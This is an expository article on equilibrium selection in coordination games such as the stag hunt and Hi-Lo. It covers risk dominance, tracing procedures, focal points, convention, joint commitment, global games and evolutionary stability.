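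(C, C): 1 × 1 = 1

(D, D): 7 × 7 = 49

The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant, which here is (D, D). In Hi-Lo, the products are 4 for (Hi, Hi) and 1 for (Lo, Lo). In both the coin game and the battle of the sexes, the two products are equal.

The products also have a geometrical meaning. Each point in a square can represent a pair of probabilities of choosing C, one for each player. The region where C is the best reply for both covers 1/64 of the square, and the region where D is the best reply for both covers 49/64.

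Harsanyi and Selten proved that multiplying the losses is the only way to satisfy four conditions in two-by-two games with two strict equilibria, meaning those from which anyone who departs alone does worse. First, for any such game, either one equilibrium dominates the other or they tie. Second, they tie if the game is symmetric and the players prefer different equilibria. Third, making an equilibrium more attractive to one player must not count against it, and must break a tie in its favour. Fourth, two games in which the players have the same best replies to the same beliefs must get the same answer.

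Payoff dominance violates the last condition. Suppose that in the stag hunt each player loses 8 points whenever the *other* player chooses C:

| Altered stag hunt | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 7, 7 |

A player can't do anything about this loss, so her best replies are the same as before, and C is still right only if she is more than seven-eighths sure that the other will choose C. But the altered game is a Hi-Lo game in which hunting hare is the better outcome. Payoff dominance therefore recommends C in the original game and D in the altered one, although a player who cares only about making a best reply has the same reasons in both. This is a serious problem for presenting payoff dominance as a natural extension of individual rationality, because the principle depends on payoff differences that don't affect what either player should do on her own. Someone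 who thinks the players should ask what is best for them jointly will find nothing odd in this, since the 8 points matter a good deal to the pair.

### The tracing procedure

Larger games have no such simple formula, and Harsanyi and Selten define risk dominance with a tracing procedure. It starts with a belief about what each player will do and adjusts the players' plans step by step until they form an equilibrium.

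To find the starting belief, suppose Ann thinks Bob already knows whether (C, C) or (D, D) is the solution of the stag hunt. She gives (C, C) probability *z* and chooses her best reply, which is C if *z* is above 7/8. Bob doesn't know her *z*, so he treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely and concludes that she will choose C with probability 1/8. Ann reasons the same way about Bob.

The players then move gradually from this belief to each other's actual plans. At each step, a player's payoff is

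*t* × (payoff against the other's current plan) + (1 − *t*) × (payoff against the starting belief)

where *t* rises from 0 to 1. At *t* = 0 each player simply makes a best reply to the starting belief. At *t* = 1 they are playing the original game. With a starting probability of 1/8 for C, both players begin with D, and neither ever has a reason to switch, so the procedure ends at (D, D). In Hi-Lo the starting probability of Hi is 2/3, and the procedure begins and ends at (Hi, Hi).

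The adjustments matter when the first plans don't match. Suppose Ann starts out certain that Bob will hunt stag, while Bob thinks there is an even chance that she will. Ann plans C and Bob plans D. As *t* rises, Ann gives more weight to Bob's actual plan, and at *t* = 1/8 she switches to D. Bob wouldn't switch to C until *t* = 3/4, so Ann switches first and they end at (D, D). For Bob to switch first, he would have to start out more than 6/7 sure that Ann would choose C.

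If he starts at exactly 6/7, both want to switch at the same moment and the path splits. Harsanyi and Selten's logarithmic version of the procedure handles such cases by penalizing any probability close to zero, then gradually removing the penalty. It always leads to a single equilibrium, though in a tie like this one it is the mixed one.

The procedure gives definite answers and is still in use. *General Social Agents* (2025) includes a computer program, modelled on Harsanyi and Selten's theory, that returns one solution for any symmetric two-player game. But the procedure's justification still depends on the principle of indifference. Instead of assuming that Ann is equally likely to choose C or D, Bob now assumes that her confidence is equally likely to take any value, and nothing in the idea of a best reply requires this. A technical problem also arises in games larger than two by two,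 where one equilibrium may risk-dominate a second, and the second a third, without the first dominating the third.

Dong and Zhang (2026) show how much depends on such details in *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*. In the games they study, players get something only if they all choose the same option, though they may get different amounts. Dong and Zhang use a procedure related to Harsanyi's, in which each player maximises a weight times her expected payoff, plus the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities she gives to her options. When the weight is zero, she gives every option the same probability. As the weight grows, her payoffs count for more.

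For two players and any number of options, the path from equal probabilities leads to the outcome with the largest sum of square roots,

√(first player's payoff) + √(second player's payoff)

provided that one outcome has the largest sum. The rule always selects an outcome that is better for both players than all the others, so it selects (Hi, Hi). When the players disagree, it can depart from risk dominance. If one outcome pays 16 and 1 and the other pays 6 to each, the sums are 5 and about 4.9, so the rule favours the first, while the products are 16 and 36, so risk dominance favours the second. The rule can also differ from choosing the largest total, and it doesn't carry over to three players. In Dong and Zhang's counterexample, one outcome pays 16, 1 and 1 and the other pays 4.41 to each. The square roots favour the second, by 6.3 to 6, but the path leads to the first.

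Dong and Zhang prove where the path goes, given its starting point and the logarithmic term. They don't obtain a comparable rule for other ways of smoothing the players' choices. Two people who both wanted to reason their way to an equilibrium would therefore have to settle on the same method beforehand, and choosing a method is itself a coordination problem.

### Why an agreement to hunt stag may convey nothing

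A more intuitive defence of payoff dominance is that players who could talk would agree on the better equilibrium. Since it is an equilibrium, neither would have a reason to break the agreement. If rational players can see what they would agree on, perhaps they don't need to talk.

Aumann attacked this defence in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*. Suppose Ann and Bob discuss the stag hunt before playing it, and Bob promises to choose C. If he means to choose C, he wants Ann to do the same, because he will then get 9 instead of 0. But if he means to choose D, he still wants her to choose C, because he will then get 8 instead of 7. He has a reason to make the promise either way, so Ann learns nothing from it about what he will do. She already knew that he wanted her to choose C, since the payoffs are common knowledge.

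Suppose Ann initially thought there was an even chance that Bob would choose C. If he would make the promise whatever he intended, hearing it should not change her estimate, and D is still the better choice for her. The promise would make her more than seven-eighths sure that he would choose C only if he were less than one-seventh as likely to make it when he meant to choose D as when he meant to choose C. That might be true of people who hate lying, but then their payoffs should include that hatred, which would make the game different from Aumann's. Charness (1998) tested the argument experimentally, but the argument is about what a promise would convey between players who care only about the payoffs in the table.

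It does not apply to Hi-Lo. If Bob means to choose Lo, he wants Ann to choose Lo too, so that he gets 1 instead of nothing. He then has no reason to promise Hi, so if he does promise it, Ann can take this as evidence that he means it. In the stag hunt, by contrast, a player who hunts hare can gain from misleading the other, because he gets an extra point if the other goes after the stag. The altered stag hunt above removes that gain, so a player has no reason to promise C while planning D.

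Even in Hi-Lo, this shows only that talk could help. Ann and Bob could still ignore what they say to each other and choose Lo. The original puzzle also concerned players who can't talk.

Harsanyi and Selten discuss Aumann's argument in the postscript to their book. They concede that talk alone might not bring players to the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and conclude that anyone who considers payoff dominance essential to rationality must "explicitly incorporate it into one's concept of rationality". Payoff dominance has to be an axiom, because players who lack the principle won't acquire it by communicating.

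Harsanyi later gave up the axiom, and Gold and Colman report that Aumann's argument persuaded him. *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi 1995) replaced the earlier theory with one that measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy. From these measures it estimates a theoretical probability that each equilibrium will emerge. The solution is the most probable equilibrium, provided no other is equally probable.

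Aumann's argument gives less reason to abandon payoff dominance in Hi-Lo, where a promise to choose the better option is credible. A theory without the payoff-dominance axiom can still recommend Hi there, because (Hi, Hi) is also risk-dominant. But it would then recommend Hi because Hi is a best reply to a wider range of beliefs than Lo is, which is also why it recommends hare in the stag hunt. Most people who find Hi obvious would instead say that (Hi, Hi) is better for both players.

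## Salience, convention and commitment

Unlike in Hi-Lo, the two equilibria in the coin game have the same payoffs, so under a theory that considers only payoffs, players should match half the time. But in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) reports that 36 of the 42 people he informally asked chose heads, so two of them picked at random would match about three times in four. This suggests that something other than payoffs selects the equilibrium in the coin game, and perhaps in Hi-Lo too.

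### Schelling's focal points

Schelling introduces the idea with a man who loses his wife in a department store when they have no plan for finding each other. He can't simply predict where she will go, because she will go wherever she thinks he will. Each has to find a place so obvious that the other will find it obvious too. Schelling calls such an outcome a focal point. Precedent, symmetry, the layout of the store or a private joke might create one, depending on who the people are. Two mathematicians lost in an irregularly shaped area might meet at its centre of gravity, which wouldn't occur to most people.

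A good clue has to lead to only one option. If a map has three houses, two people who each head for a house at random have only a one in three chance of meeting, even if houses are the most prominent things on the map. When Schelling used a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads went to four different ones. People asked to name any positive number tend to say numbers like 3, 7, 13 or 100, but when they are trying to match each other, the most common answer is 1, because it is the only one that is smallest, whereas many numbers are favourites.

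Schelling thought that people *should* use such clues, although game theorists usually assume that the names of the options make no difference to rational play. Suppose one person picks a card from a deck of 52 and another has to guess it. If the first person wants the guess to fail, she should choose at random. If both want it to succeed, choosing at random limits their chance to one in 52. Schelling argued that a theory of how to play well must do at least as well as people do without it. The players need some rule, so the best one they can find is rational, whatever its justification.

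Sugden describes this as a pragmatic conception of rationality. Looking for the focal point is good advice for one person if others already tend to do so, the advice gets better as more people follow it, and everyone gains if everyone follows it. But the first claim rests on a fact about other people's habits. Schelling accepted this and thought that this part of game theory depends on evidence, since nobody can work out from first principles whether a partner will take a hint.

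### Payoffs as clues

Payoffs can also serve as clues. Suppose two options each pay 10 to both players if they match and nothing if they don't, and the players can't tell the options apart. They can only guess, so each can expect 5. If the payoff for matching on one option falls to 9, both players can choose the other and get 10. They gain from the cut because it lets them tell the options apart. On this view, Hi stands out in Hi-Lo much as heads does in the coin game, and even a small difference in payoffs can make an option stand out, as in the Footballers' Problem.

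Schelling also considered games like this one, where both ways of matching are equally good:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10, 10 | 0, 5 |
| **B** | 5, 0 | 10, 10 |

A player might choose B because it guarantees her at least 5, which is the kind of consideration that risk dominance captures. But she might instead treat the 5s as a cue to coordinate on (B, B), and choose B because she expects the other player to do the same.

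To tell the two motives apart, Schelling suggested replacing the 5s with other numbers and asking people what they would pay to play. Suppose someone bids $8.65 when the number is 1, $9.50 when it is 5 and $9.95 when it is 9. These bids imply that she is 85, 90 and 95 per cent sure that the other player will choose B. If she bids only $5 when the number is 0, most of the increase in her confidence comes from raising the number from 0 to 1, so she is using the number mainly as a clue.

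### Lewis on precedent and convention

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis built on Schelling's work to explain how conventions arise and persist, starting from expectations about expectations. If Ann expects Bob to expect her at the station clock, she can infer that he will go there, which gives her a reason to go too. A higher-level expectation would also work if she can infer from it what Bob will do. The regress of mutual guessing therefore does not prevent coordination between players who already have a suitable expectation at some level.

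Ann and Bob can form such expectations by talking. They don't need to promise anything. It is enough for each to state a present intention, even while keeping the right to change it. Without talking, they can rely on salience, which is how much an option stands out from the others. Lewis suggests that people may choose the salient option as a last resort, or expect others to do so, or expect others to expect it. So everyone might choose the salient option only because they think everyone else tends to choose it, even though nobody would actually have chosen it as a last resort.

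Lewis treats precedent as one kind of salience, in which an equilibrium stands out because the players reached it last time. Even a story can set a precedent. If Ann has told Bob about two people who got separated on the subway and found each other at Charles Street, Ann and Bob may both go there when they get separated on the subway.

Precedents can be ambiguous, however. Suppose that Ann phoned Bob yesterday, the line went dead, and Ann called back. Today Bob phones Ann and the line goes dead again. Following the precedent could mean that Ann calls back, because she did so yesterday, or that Bob does, because he made the original call this time. Further precedents may settle which analogy matters, but there are always countless others that nobody thinks of. According to Lewis, precedents work only because people mostly notice the same analogies.

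In Lewis's hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents came to expect the original caller to ring back. Roughly, Lewis calls a regularity in a recurring coordination problem a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do. The two people on a call may never have spoken before, and *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* distinguishes this kind of recurrence across a population from repeated dealings between the same two people. Lewis thinks each person can infer that strangers have had similar experiences, just as an American driver assumes that an oncoming driver has also mostly seen people drive on the right.

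A convention need not be a good one. Lewis says that hunters who always go after rabbits separately are following a convention, even if they would all eat better by hunting stag together. His theory explains how people can settle on one equilibrium and stay there, but not why it should be the best one.

### Gilbert's objection

In *Rationality and Salience* (1989), the philosopher Margaret Gilbert denies that salience is itself a reason to act. She imagines a kidnapper who puts two strangers, Sally and Joe, in separate cells, each with a red, a blue, a yellow and a purple button. They will go free if they press the same colour and die if they don't. Both hear a radio report over a loudspeaker about the president's birthday party, where the tablecloths, the clothes and all the food will be red.

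Red now stands out, and this is common knowledge. But Sally should press red only if Joe is likely to, and he is in the same position. The radio report gives them one more fact in common, but they still face the same regress as the players of Hi-Lo.

The philosopher Jane Heal argued that Sally and Joe have a reason to choose the salient option because it is the only way to coordinate, or at least the most reliable. Gilbert replies that they would also go free if they both pressed blue. Red is more reliable only if people tend to choose what stands out, and Gilbert has excluded that fact about people from the example. In another version, the radio announcer says that Sally and Joe both have a phobia of red and will avoid it at any cost. Red then stands out even more, but it does so because neither of them will choose it. This version refutes only the claim that salience is always a reason.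 The regress refutes the weaker claim that salience is a reason when the players have no other basis for choosing.

Goyal and Janssen (1996) report in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* that Gilbert makes the same argument about precedent. A player who remembers a past success should repeat her choice only if the other player will repeat his, and he is in the same position.

Gilbert suggests that people who coordinate by salience may do so by instinct. Each person feels drawn to what stands out, knows that others do too, and so has no reason to resist. People may then mistake this pull for a reason. She compares this to Hume's account of causation, in which we come to expect one event to follow another and then imagine a necessary connection between them.

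Gilbert and Schelling disagree less than it may seem, since both can accept that Sally should press red if she knows that people tend to choose what stands out. Schelling expects a rational player to use such knowledge, while Gilbert sets it aside to see what rationality can achieve alone. If Gilbert's argument is right, rationality alone can't explain why people tend to choose what stands out. With only two buttons, people who always avoided the one that stood out would match each other's choices just as well.

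### Joint commitment

According to *Coordination and Hyperrationality*, Gilbert's own solution is a social convention, understood as the players' joint acceptance of a principle that requires them to coordinate. She holds that such a convention is enough for coordination, though the players' rationality isn't. She later explained these conventions by joint commitment, in which two or more people commit themselves together, so that none of them can cancel the commitment alone.

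A joint commitment adds obligations and rights to expectation. If Ann and Bob had a joint commitment to meet at the clock and he doesn't come, he has failed to do something he owed her and she is entitled to complain, whereas if she merely predicted that he would come, she has made a mistake. Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, argues that the concept is important partly because many central social phenomena involve this kind of right.

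Joint commitment could also stop the regress. If Ann and Bob have jointly committed to Hi, each has a reason to choose it that doesn't begin with a prediction about the other. Each can then expect the other to choose it because of the commitment.

But if Ann keeps the commitment because she would hate to break it, her payoffs have changed, as they would under an enforceable contract. Lewis says that a promise strong enough to make one option best whatever others do gets rid of a coordination problem rather than solving it. Joint commitment can solve the original game only if it gives her a reason other than a payoff. Rationality then has to include more than making a best reply, which many game theorists would not accept.

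Joint commitment also doesn't help Sally and Joe, who have never met and can't talk. They would already need to belong to a group with a suitable principle, and know this about each other. People who can talk are in a much better position.

*Coordination and Hyperrationality* accepts that agents who are rational in the game theorist's sense may fail to coordinate. But it argues that fully rational agents, who make rational use of what rationality permits, may succeed without jointly accepting a principle. If so, joint commitment isn't necessary for coordination. Showing that the players could count on success would also require explaining why both would use their permission in the same way.

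In *Social convention revisited*, Gilbert (2008) holds that her account and Lewis's are compatible. Her account is meant to capture the everyday concept of a social convention, but she allows that his may describe an important phenomenon even if it doesn't fit that concept. This seems right, since people can fall into a habit of matching each other without owing each other anything.

### Redescribing the options

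David Gauthier tried to bring salience into the theory of rational choice by changing how the players describe their options. In his example, which Sugden recounts, a traveller is going from Leicester to London in 1910 to meet a friend. They discover too late that two trains, one on the Midland line and one on the Great Central, arrive at different stations at the same minute. Each gets a payoff of 5 if they choose the same train and nothing otherwise. Both know that the Midland line carries more passengers, but neither cares which train they use.

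Gauthier agreed that this fact isn't itself a reason to choose the Midland, because it doesn't affect the payoffs. But he thought that the friends could see their options as seeking the salient train or ignoring salience and picking a train at random:

| | Seek | Ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Seek** | 5, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **Ignore** | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

There is now one best equilibrium, so Gauthier's principle of coordination applies. But the players hardly need the principle, because seeking salience is never worse than ignoring it and is sometimes better.

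Gilbert objects that each player has a reason to adopt this description only if the other does. The table also leaves out the option of deliberately choosing the less busy line. If we add it, there are again two equilibria worth 5 to each player.

Michael Bacharach's version avoids part of this difficulty, because his players don't choose their descriptions. They simply have whatever descriptions come to mind. Suppose that two people must each take one of three objects, two blue and one red, and that they win a prize if they take the same one. They can't tell the blue objects apart in any way they could both use. Each can take the red one, take a blue one or take any of the three. Their chances of matching are:

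| | The red one | A blue one | Any |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The red one** | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| **A blue one** | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| **Any** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If both take the red one, they always match. If both pick a blue one at random, they match half the time, and if both pick at random from all three objects, they match a third of the time. Bacharach's own example uses a circle and nine triangles, so the chances are 1, 1/9 and 1/10.

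If the prize is worth 2, both choosing red is worth 2, both choosing blue is worth 1 on average, and choosing different colours is worth nothing. These are the payoffs of Hi-Lo. The third option, taking any object at random, means choosing red with probability 1/3 and blue with probability 2/3, as in the mixed equilibrium of Hi-Lo.

Bacharach's redescription explains why red stands out even though matching on any object wins the same prize. But it doesn't solve the problem, because it is still an equilibrium for both players to take a blue object, just as (Lo, Lo) is in Hi-Lo. It replaces the question of why players should choose the salient object with the question of why they should choose Hi. Sugden finds the second question intuitively less puzzling, but best-reply reasoning doesn't answer it either.

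Redescribing a game can even reverse the ranking of its outcomes. In one of Schelling's games, two players can match in four ways. Three pay each player 10 and one pays 9, and nothing else distinguishes them. Players who both aim for a 10 match only a third of the time, so they get 10/3 on average. They do better if they both aim for the 9, which they get every time.

The method fails when there is only one object of each kind. With one red and one blue object, both "take the red one" and "take the blue one" always lead to a match. Counting similar options therefore can't explain why most people choose heads in the coin game.

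### Players without shared labels

Two players can't use names like "heads" or "red" to coordinate if neither knows which of her options corresponds to which of the other's. Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller studied this case in 1990. They assumed that a player must treat options alike if she can't distinguish them, and that players in indistinguishable positions must use the same strategy. In the coin game, the players must therefore choose each option with equal probability. With *k* options, they match in a single round with probability 1/*k*.

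Repetition can create the missing labels. With three options, the players match in the first round one time in three. If they fail, the third option is the only one that neither has chosen, so both can choose it from the second round on. If they match, the option they chose is the only one they can both identify, so they should keep choosing it.

Coordination is harder with two options. After a mismatch, the players have chosen different options, so neither option stands out and they have to randomise again. The first match takes two rounds on average. It lets the players tell the options apart, because they have used one and not the other. They could then coordinate perfectly by repeating the first option forever or by alternating, so, as Goyal and Janssen point out, they now have to coordinate on how to continue.

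### Can rational players learn to match?

Goyal and Janssen argue that rationality alone doesn't guarantee that players of the coin game will learn to match, even if they play forever and see every past choice. Suppose Ann and Bob have both just chosen heads. Ann may conclude that they will always choose heads, while Bob concludes that they will alternate, and both conclusions fit what has happened. Any record of past choices, however long, fits infinitely many continuations. This is the ordinary problem of induction, but each player is also trying to predict someone who is learning too and may therefore change.

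Even "do the same again" can be ambiguous. Adapting an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, Goyal and Janssen imagine players who classify their options differently. One player's word for an option might cover heads until a certain date and tails afterwards. When the date arrives, she will switch to tails and believe that she is repeating her earlier choice, but the other player will think that she has changed it.

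Players do not always correct their mistakes. Ann might keep choosing tails and Bob heads because each expects the other to switch in the next round.

A theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer (1993) seems to give a more hopeful answer. Each player starts by assigning probabilities to the strategies the other might use in the whole repeated game. The players update these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each round and choose what is best for them in the long run. They eventually predict each other's play accurately and approach an equilibrium of the repeated game if their initial probabilities contain what Kalai and Lehrer call a grain of truth. In its simplest form, this condition requires each player to give some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using.

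For example, suppose that Bob will always choose heads, but Ann is certain that he will switch to tails at some point and stay there. She gives a probability of 2/3 to tails from the first round, 2/9 to one round of heads and then tails, 2/27 to two rounds of heads and then tails, and so on. However many times Bob has chosen heads, she still thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that he will choose heads in the next round. She therefore always chooses tails, and they never match.

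Now suppose that Ann gives a 1 per cent probability to Bob always choosing heads, and reduces her other probabilities in proportion. After seeing heads four times, she thinks heads is about 63 per cent likely in the next round, so she switches to heads. From then on they always match.

Goyal and Janssen ask why Ann's initial beliefs should contain this grain of truth. An infinitely repeated game has uncountably many strategies, too many to fit even in an infinite list, but Ann can give positive probability to only as many as would fit in such a list. She will probably have included Bob's strategy only if they share some idea of which strategies are normal, which is already a kind of convention. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires only a weaker condition, about the possible sequences of choices rather than the strategies behind them, but Goyal and Janssen raise the same objection to it. Later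 results allow looser beliefs if the players need to predict only the near future, so the shared convention can be vaguer.

The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. They might alternate between heads and tails, or randomise evenly forever and match only half the time. In a repeated game of Hi-Lo, they might learn to predict each other perfectly and choose Lo in every round.

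Goyal and Janssen conclude that some conventions must already exist before rational learning can explain others. Learning can still be explained in practice, since people may begin with similar instincts and notice similar analogies, as Gilbert and Lewis suggest. But these starting points are not products of rational choice. Goyal and Janssen leave aside evolutionary models, in which players need not be perfectly rational.

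## Selection by repetition, noise and evolution

So far the players have known exactly which game they were in and have never chosen an option by mistake. Relaxing either assumption, even slightly, can single out one equilibrium. Some ways of relaxing them favour the risk-dominant equilibrium, while others favour the one that is better for everybody.

### Slightly uncertain payoffs

Suppose Ann and Bob each choose between a safe option worth *x* and a risky one that pays 4 if both choose it and nothing otherwise.

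| | Risky | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Risky** | 4, 4 | 0, *x* |
| **Safe** | *x*, 0 | *x*, *x* |

If *x* is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 4, both ways of matching are equilibria. Now suppose that neither player sees *x* exactly. Both start out believing that *x* is equally likely to be any number in a range that extends below 0 and above 4, and each then gets a private signal of *x* with a small random error. This is a global game. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) developed the method for games with two players and two options.

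If Ann's signal is above 4, she expects the safe option to be worth more than 4, so she chooses it whatever Bob does. If her signal is exactly 4, Bob's is equally likely to be higher or lower than hers. He will choose the safe option if his signal is higher, so the risky option is worth at most ½ × 4 = 2 to her, and she should choose the safe one. The same is true for signals slightly below 4. Bob can work this out, which makes the risky option less attractive to him at slightly lower signals. If the errors are at most 0.1 in either direction, with all sizes equally likely, the first round of this reasoning rules out the risky option for signals above about 3.85, and the next for signals above about 3.73. Further rounds bring the limit down towards 2, where the safe option is no longer worth more than an even chance of 4.

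The same reasoning works upwards from signals below 0, where the risky option is better whatever the other player does. Each player ends up choosing the safe option if her signal is above 2 and the risky one if it is below 2. Risk dominance also switches at 2, because a player who deviates alone from the safe equilibrium loses *x*, while one who deviates alone from the risky equilibrium loses 4 − *x*. Van Damme and Carlsson prove that in two-by-two games generally, eliminating dominated strategies in this way leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors approach zero.

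This can happen even when both players know that they would both gain by choosing the risky option, as they do if *x* is 3 and both signals are close to 3. If Ann's signal is 3, Bob's might be 3.2, in which case he would think that hers might be 3.4. After five such steps, the chain reaches a signal of 4. Smaller errors only make the chain longer. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, trace the result to this lack of common knowledge. They interpret *x* as the number of hares in Rousseau's forest, which each hunter estimates by looking around. A hunter may give up on the stag because another might think that a third has seen too many hares to bother with it.

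Global games also provide a better basis for even odds than the principle of indifference. A player whose signal is exactly at the cut-off thinks the other player is equally likely to choose either option, because the other's signal is equally likely to be above or below her own. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) extends this to a class of games with many players and two options. Each player can find the right choice by assuming that the proportion of others who choose the risky option is equally likely to be anything from none to all. Morris and Shin describe this as a short-cut for finding the outcome, not as an account of how the players reason. Away from the cut-off, a player with a precise signal is almost certain what the others will do.

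The argument works only if the players initially think that each option might turn out to be best whatever the other player does. In Hi-Lo it selects Hi, but only if the players are not completely sure that they are playing Hi-Lo. In Aumann's stag hunt it selects hare.

### Why the kind of uncertainty matters

The players in a global game are uncertain about the same number, so Ann can infer something about Bob's signal from her own. Van Damme and Carlsson also consider hunters whose payoffs vary independently. Suppose that the safe option is normally worth 3.5, but each hunter has a separate 1 per cent chance of coming across a hare worth 5. If each hunts stag unless this happens, a hunter with an ordinary hare can expect 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 from the stag, which is more than 3.5, so this is an equilibrium. She learns nothing about Bob's hare from her own, so the chain of doubts never starts.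 Always hunting hare is also an equilibrium, so this kind of uncertainty doesn't select between the two. Van Damme and Carlsson think both kinds are informative and that which one to use depends on the context.

The global game and Harsanyi and Selten's theory agree when there are two hunters, but they can disagree when there are three. Suppose that all three are needed to catch the stag, which is worth 4 to each of them, and that a hare is worth 1.4. In the global game, a hunter at the cut-off is equally likely to have the highest, middle or lowest of the three signals. The chance that both of the others have lower signals than hers, and so hunt stag, is therefore one-third. Hunting stag is worth 4/3 to her on average, so she hunts hare. In Harsanyi and Selten's theory, she starts by expecting each of the others to hunt stag with probability 0.65, independently of each other. Hunting stag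 is then worth 4 × 0.65² = 1.69 on average, so she hunts stag.

*Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* extends the approach to games with any number of players and options, where a higher choice by one player makes higher choices more attractive to the others. A unique outcome still survives as the errors vanish, but which outcome survives may depend on their fine details.

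### Rare mistakes in a large population

Another approach requires much less reasoning. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* quotes a 1950 passage in which Nash imagined large populations of people who need not understand the whole game but learn from experience how well each strategy does. If more than seven-eighths of such a population initially hunts stag in Aumann's game, stag is the better choice and the others will switch to it. If fewer do, everyone ends up hunting hare.

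Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, removed this dependence by assuming that players always have some chance of choosing the wrong option. Otherwise, players switch to whichever option is currently doing better, without foreseeing how the population will change.

Imagine a population of 80. If everybody hunts stag, 11 people have to switch by mistake before hare becomes the better choice for the rest. If everybody hunts hare, 71 have to switch before stag becomes better. Leaving the stag equilibrium thus takes mistakes by about one-eighth of the population, and leaving the hare equilibrium takes mistakes by about seven-eighths. If each person errs with a small probability ε in each period, the chances of these two events are roughly proportional to

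ε¹¹ and ε⁷¹.

As ε gets smaller, the chance of leaving hare shrinks far faster than the chance of leaving stag, so the population spends almost all its time hunting hare. Game theorists call a state stochastically stable if the share of time a population spends in it doesn't approach zero as mistakes become rarer.

In Hi-Lo, leaving Lo takes mistakes by about a third of the population and leaving Hi takes mistakes by about two-thirds, so Hi is stochastically stable. Yildiz (2024) introduces the method in *Learning* with a game that has these payoffs. In the coin game, leaving either equilibrium takes mistakes by half the population, so both are stochastically stable. Peyton Young independently developed a similar model in which players respond to others' recent actions. In symmetric two-by-two games with two equilibria, counting mistakes always favours the risk-dominant equilibrium, if there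 is one.

The selection can be extremely slow. If each person errs 1 per cent of the time, 11 or more of the 80 will err in the same period only about once in 1.8 billion periods. A population that starts out hunting stag may therefore keep doing so for any practical length of time. Change can be much faster when people interact only with their neighbours, because a few mistakes can then switch a small area to the other equilibrium.

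The result also requires mistakes to be about equally likely everywhere. If people instead take much more care when stag is the better choice, and err with probability ε⁷ rather than ε, the chance of leaving the stag equilibrium is roughly proportional to ε⁷⁷. This is smaller than ε⁷¹ when ε is small, so stag becomes the stable outcome. How people learn can also matter. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* compares people who learn from others with people who form their own beliefs and respond to them, and finds that learning from others leads to cooperation more often in a family of generalised stag hunts.

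### Repeated play with a forgetful partner

Mistakes favour the better equilibrium in Aumann and Sorin's model, where two people repeatedly play a game with common interests. Repetition isn't enough by itself, since always choosing Lo is still an equilibrium of repeated Hi-Lo. But each player also gives a small probability to the other being an automaton that follows a fixed strategy and responds only to her last few moves. The possible automata include every one that always makes the same choice. Aumann and Sorin prove that there are then equilibria in which neither player randomises, and that in all of them both players average close to the best payoff.

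To see why, suppose Ann and Bob were in an equilibrium of the repeated stag hunt in which they always hunted hare and got 7 each. Ann could start hunting stag in every round. Bob would see that she had departed from her equilibrium strategy and conclude that she was an automaton. He would then experiment to find out which one, discover that it always hunts stag, and hunt stag too. If this took 20 rounds and Ann got nothing in any of them, she would lose 140. She would then gain 2 per round and make up the loss in 70 rounds. In a long enough game this is worth doing, so hunting hare forever can't have been an equilibrium.

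The automata need short memories because Bob must be willing to experiment, and an automaton with a long memory might punish him forever for a single wrong move. Aumann and Sorin give an example in which the fear of meeting such an automaton keeps both players at a payoff of 2 when each could get 3. The argument can also fail with three players, because two of them can use each other's moves as reminders to keep punishing the third. In the battle of the sexes, each player would want to pose as an automaton that insists on that player's favourite outcome, and there is no equilibrium without randomising.

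Even when players have common interests, equilibria in which they randomise can have low payoffs. In one of Aumann and Sorin's examples, a single pair of choices gives each player 1 and every other pair gives nothing. Even in a game this easy, players who randomise in the first round can end up with an average of about 3/4, and other mixed equilibria give almost nothing.

Anderlini and Sabourian (1997), in *Cooperation and Computability in N-Player Games*, obtain a similar result for any finite number of players by assuming that each strategy is one a computer program could carry out. All the uncooperative programs can then be listed. A player can rule out the first program on the list by making a move it would not make, then rule out the second in the same way, and so on. After enough rounds, the remaining programs are so improbable that the others expect her to cooperate. The players take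 turns doing this. The last player gains by cooperating once all the others have shown that they will, so the second-to-last gains by giving her own signal, and the argument works back to the first. With infinitely many players there is no last player to start from, and the result fails.

### Small groups that change together

In Mailath and colleagues' model, people choose and make mistakes independently. If everyone hunts hare, nobody gains by switching to stag alone, but five friends who hunt only with each other would all gain by switching together. In *Small Group Coordination*, Peski (2004) adds such joint switches to the model and assumes that small groups make them much more often than large ones.

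The outcome then depends on who interacts with whom. If the population consists of small, separate groups, each group can switch to stag whatever the rest of the population does, and the population ends up at the better equilibrium. If people are matched at random across a large population, a few friends who switch together still mostly meet hare hunters. They gain only if each would have gained by switching alone, so joint changes make almost no difference and the population ends up at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

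Peski also shows that small groups can make things worse. Suppose people choose between a wide network and a network of small groups, and everyone would be better off if all chose the wide one. A small group can move into its own network together but cannot move the population to the wide network. The population may therefore split into small groups even though the wide network is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. *Coalitional stochastic stability (2008)* likewise argues that counting individual mistakes can give unrealistic results when people can act in coalitions.

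### Scouting and a taste for risk

Hunters can often see what equipment their companions carry. In Kuhle (2026), *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, players first prepare for stag or hare, then get a noisy signal of each other's preparations, and then decide whether to go ahead. If either refuses, both start again, which causes a small delay.

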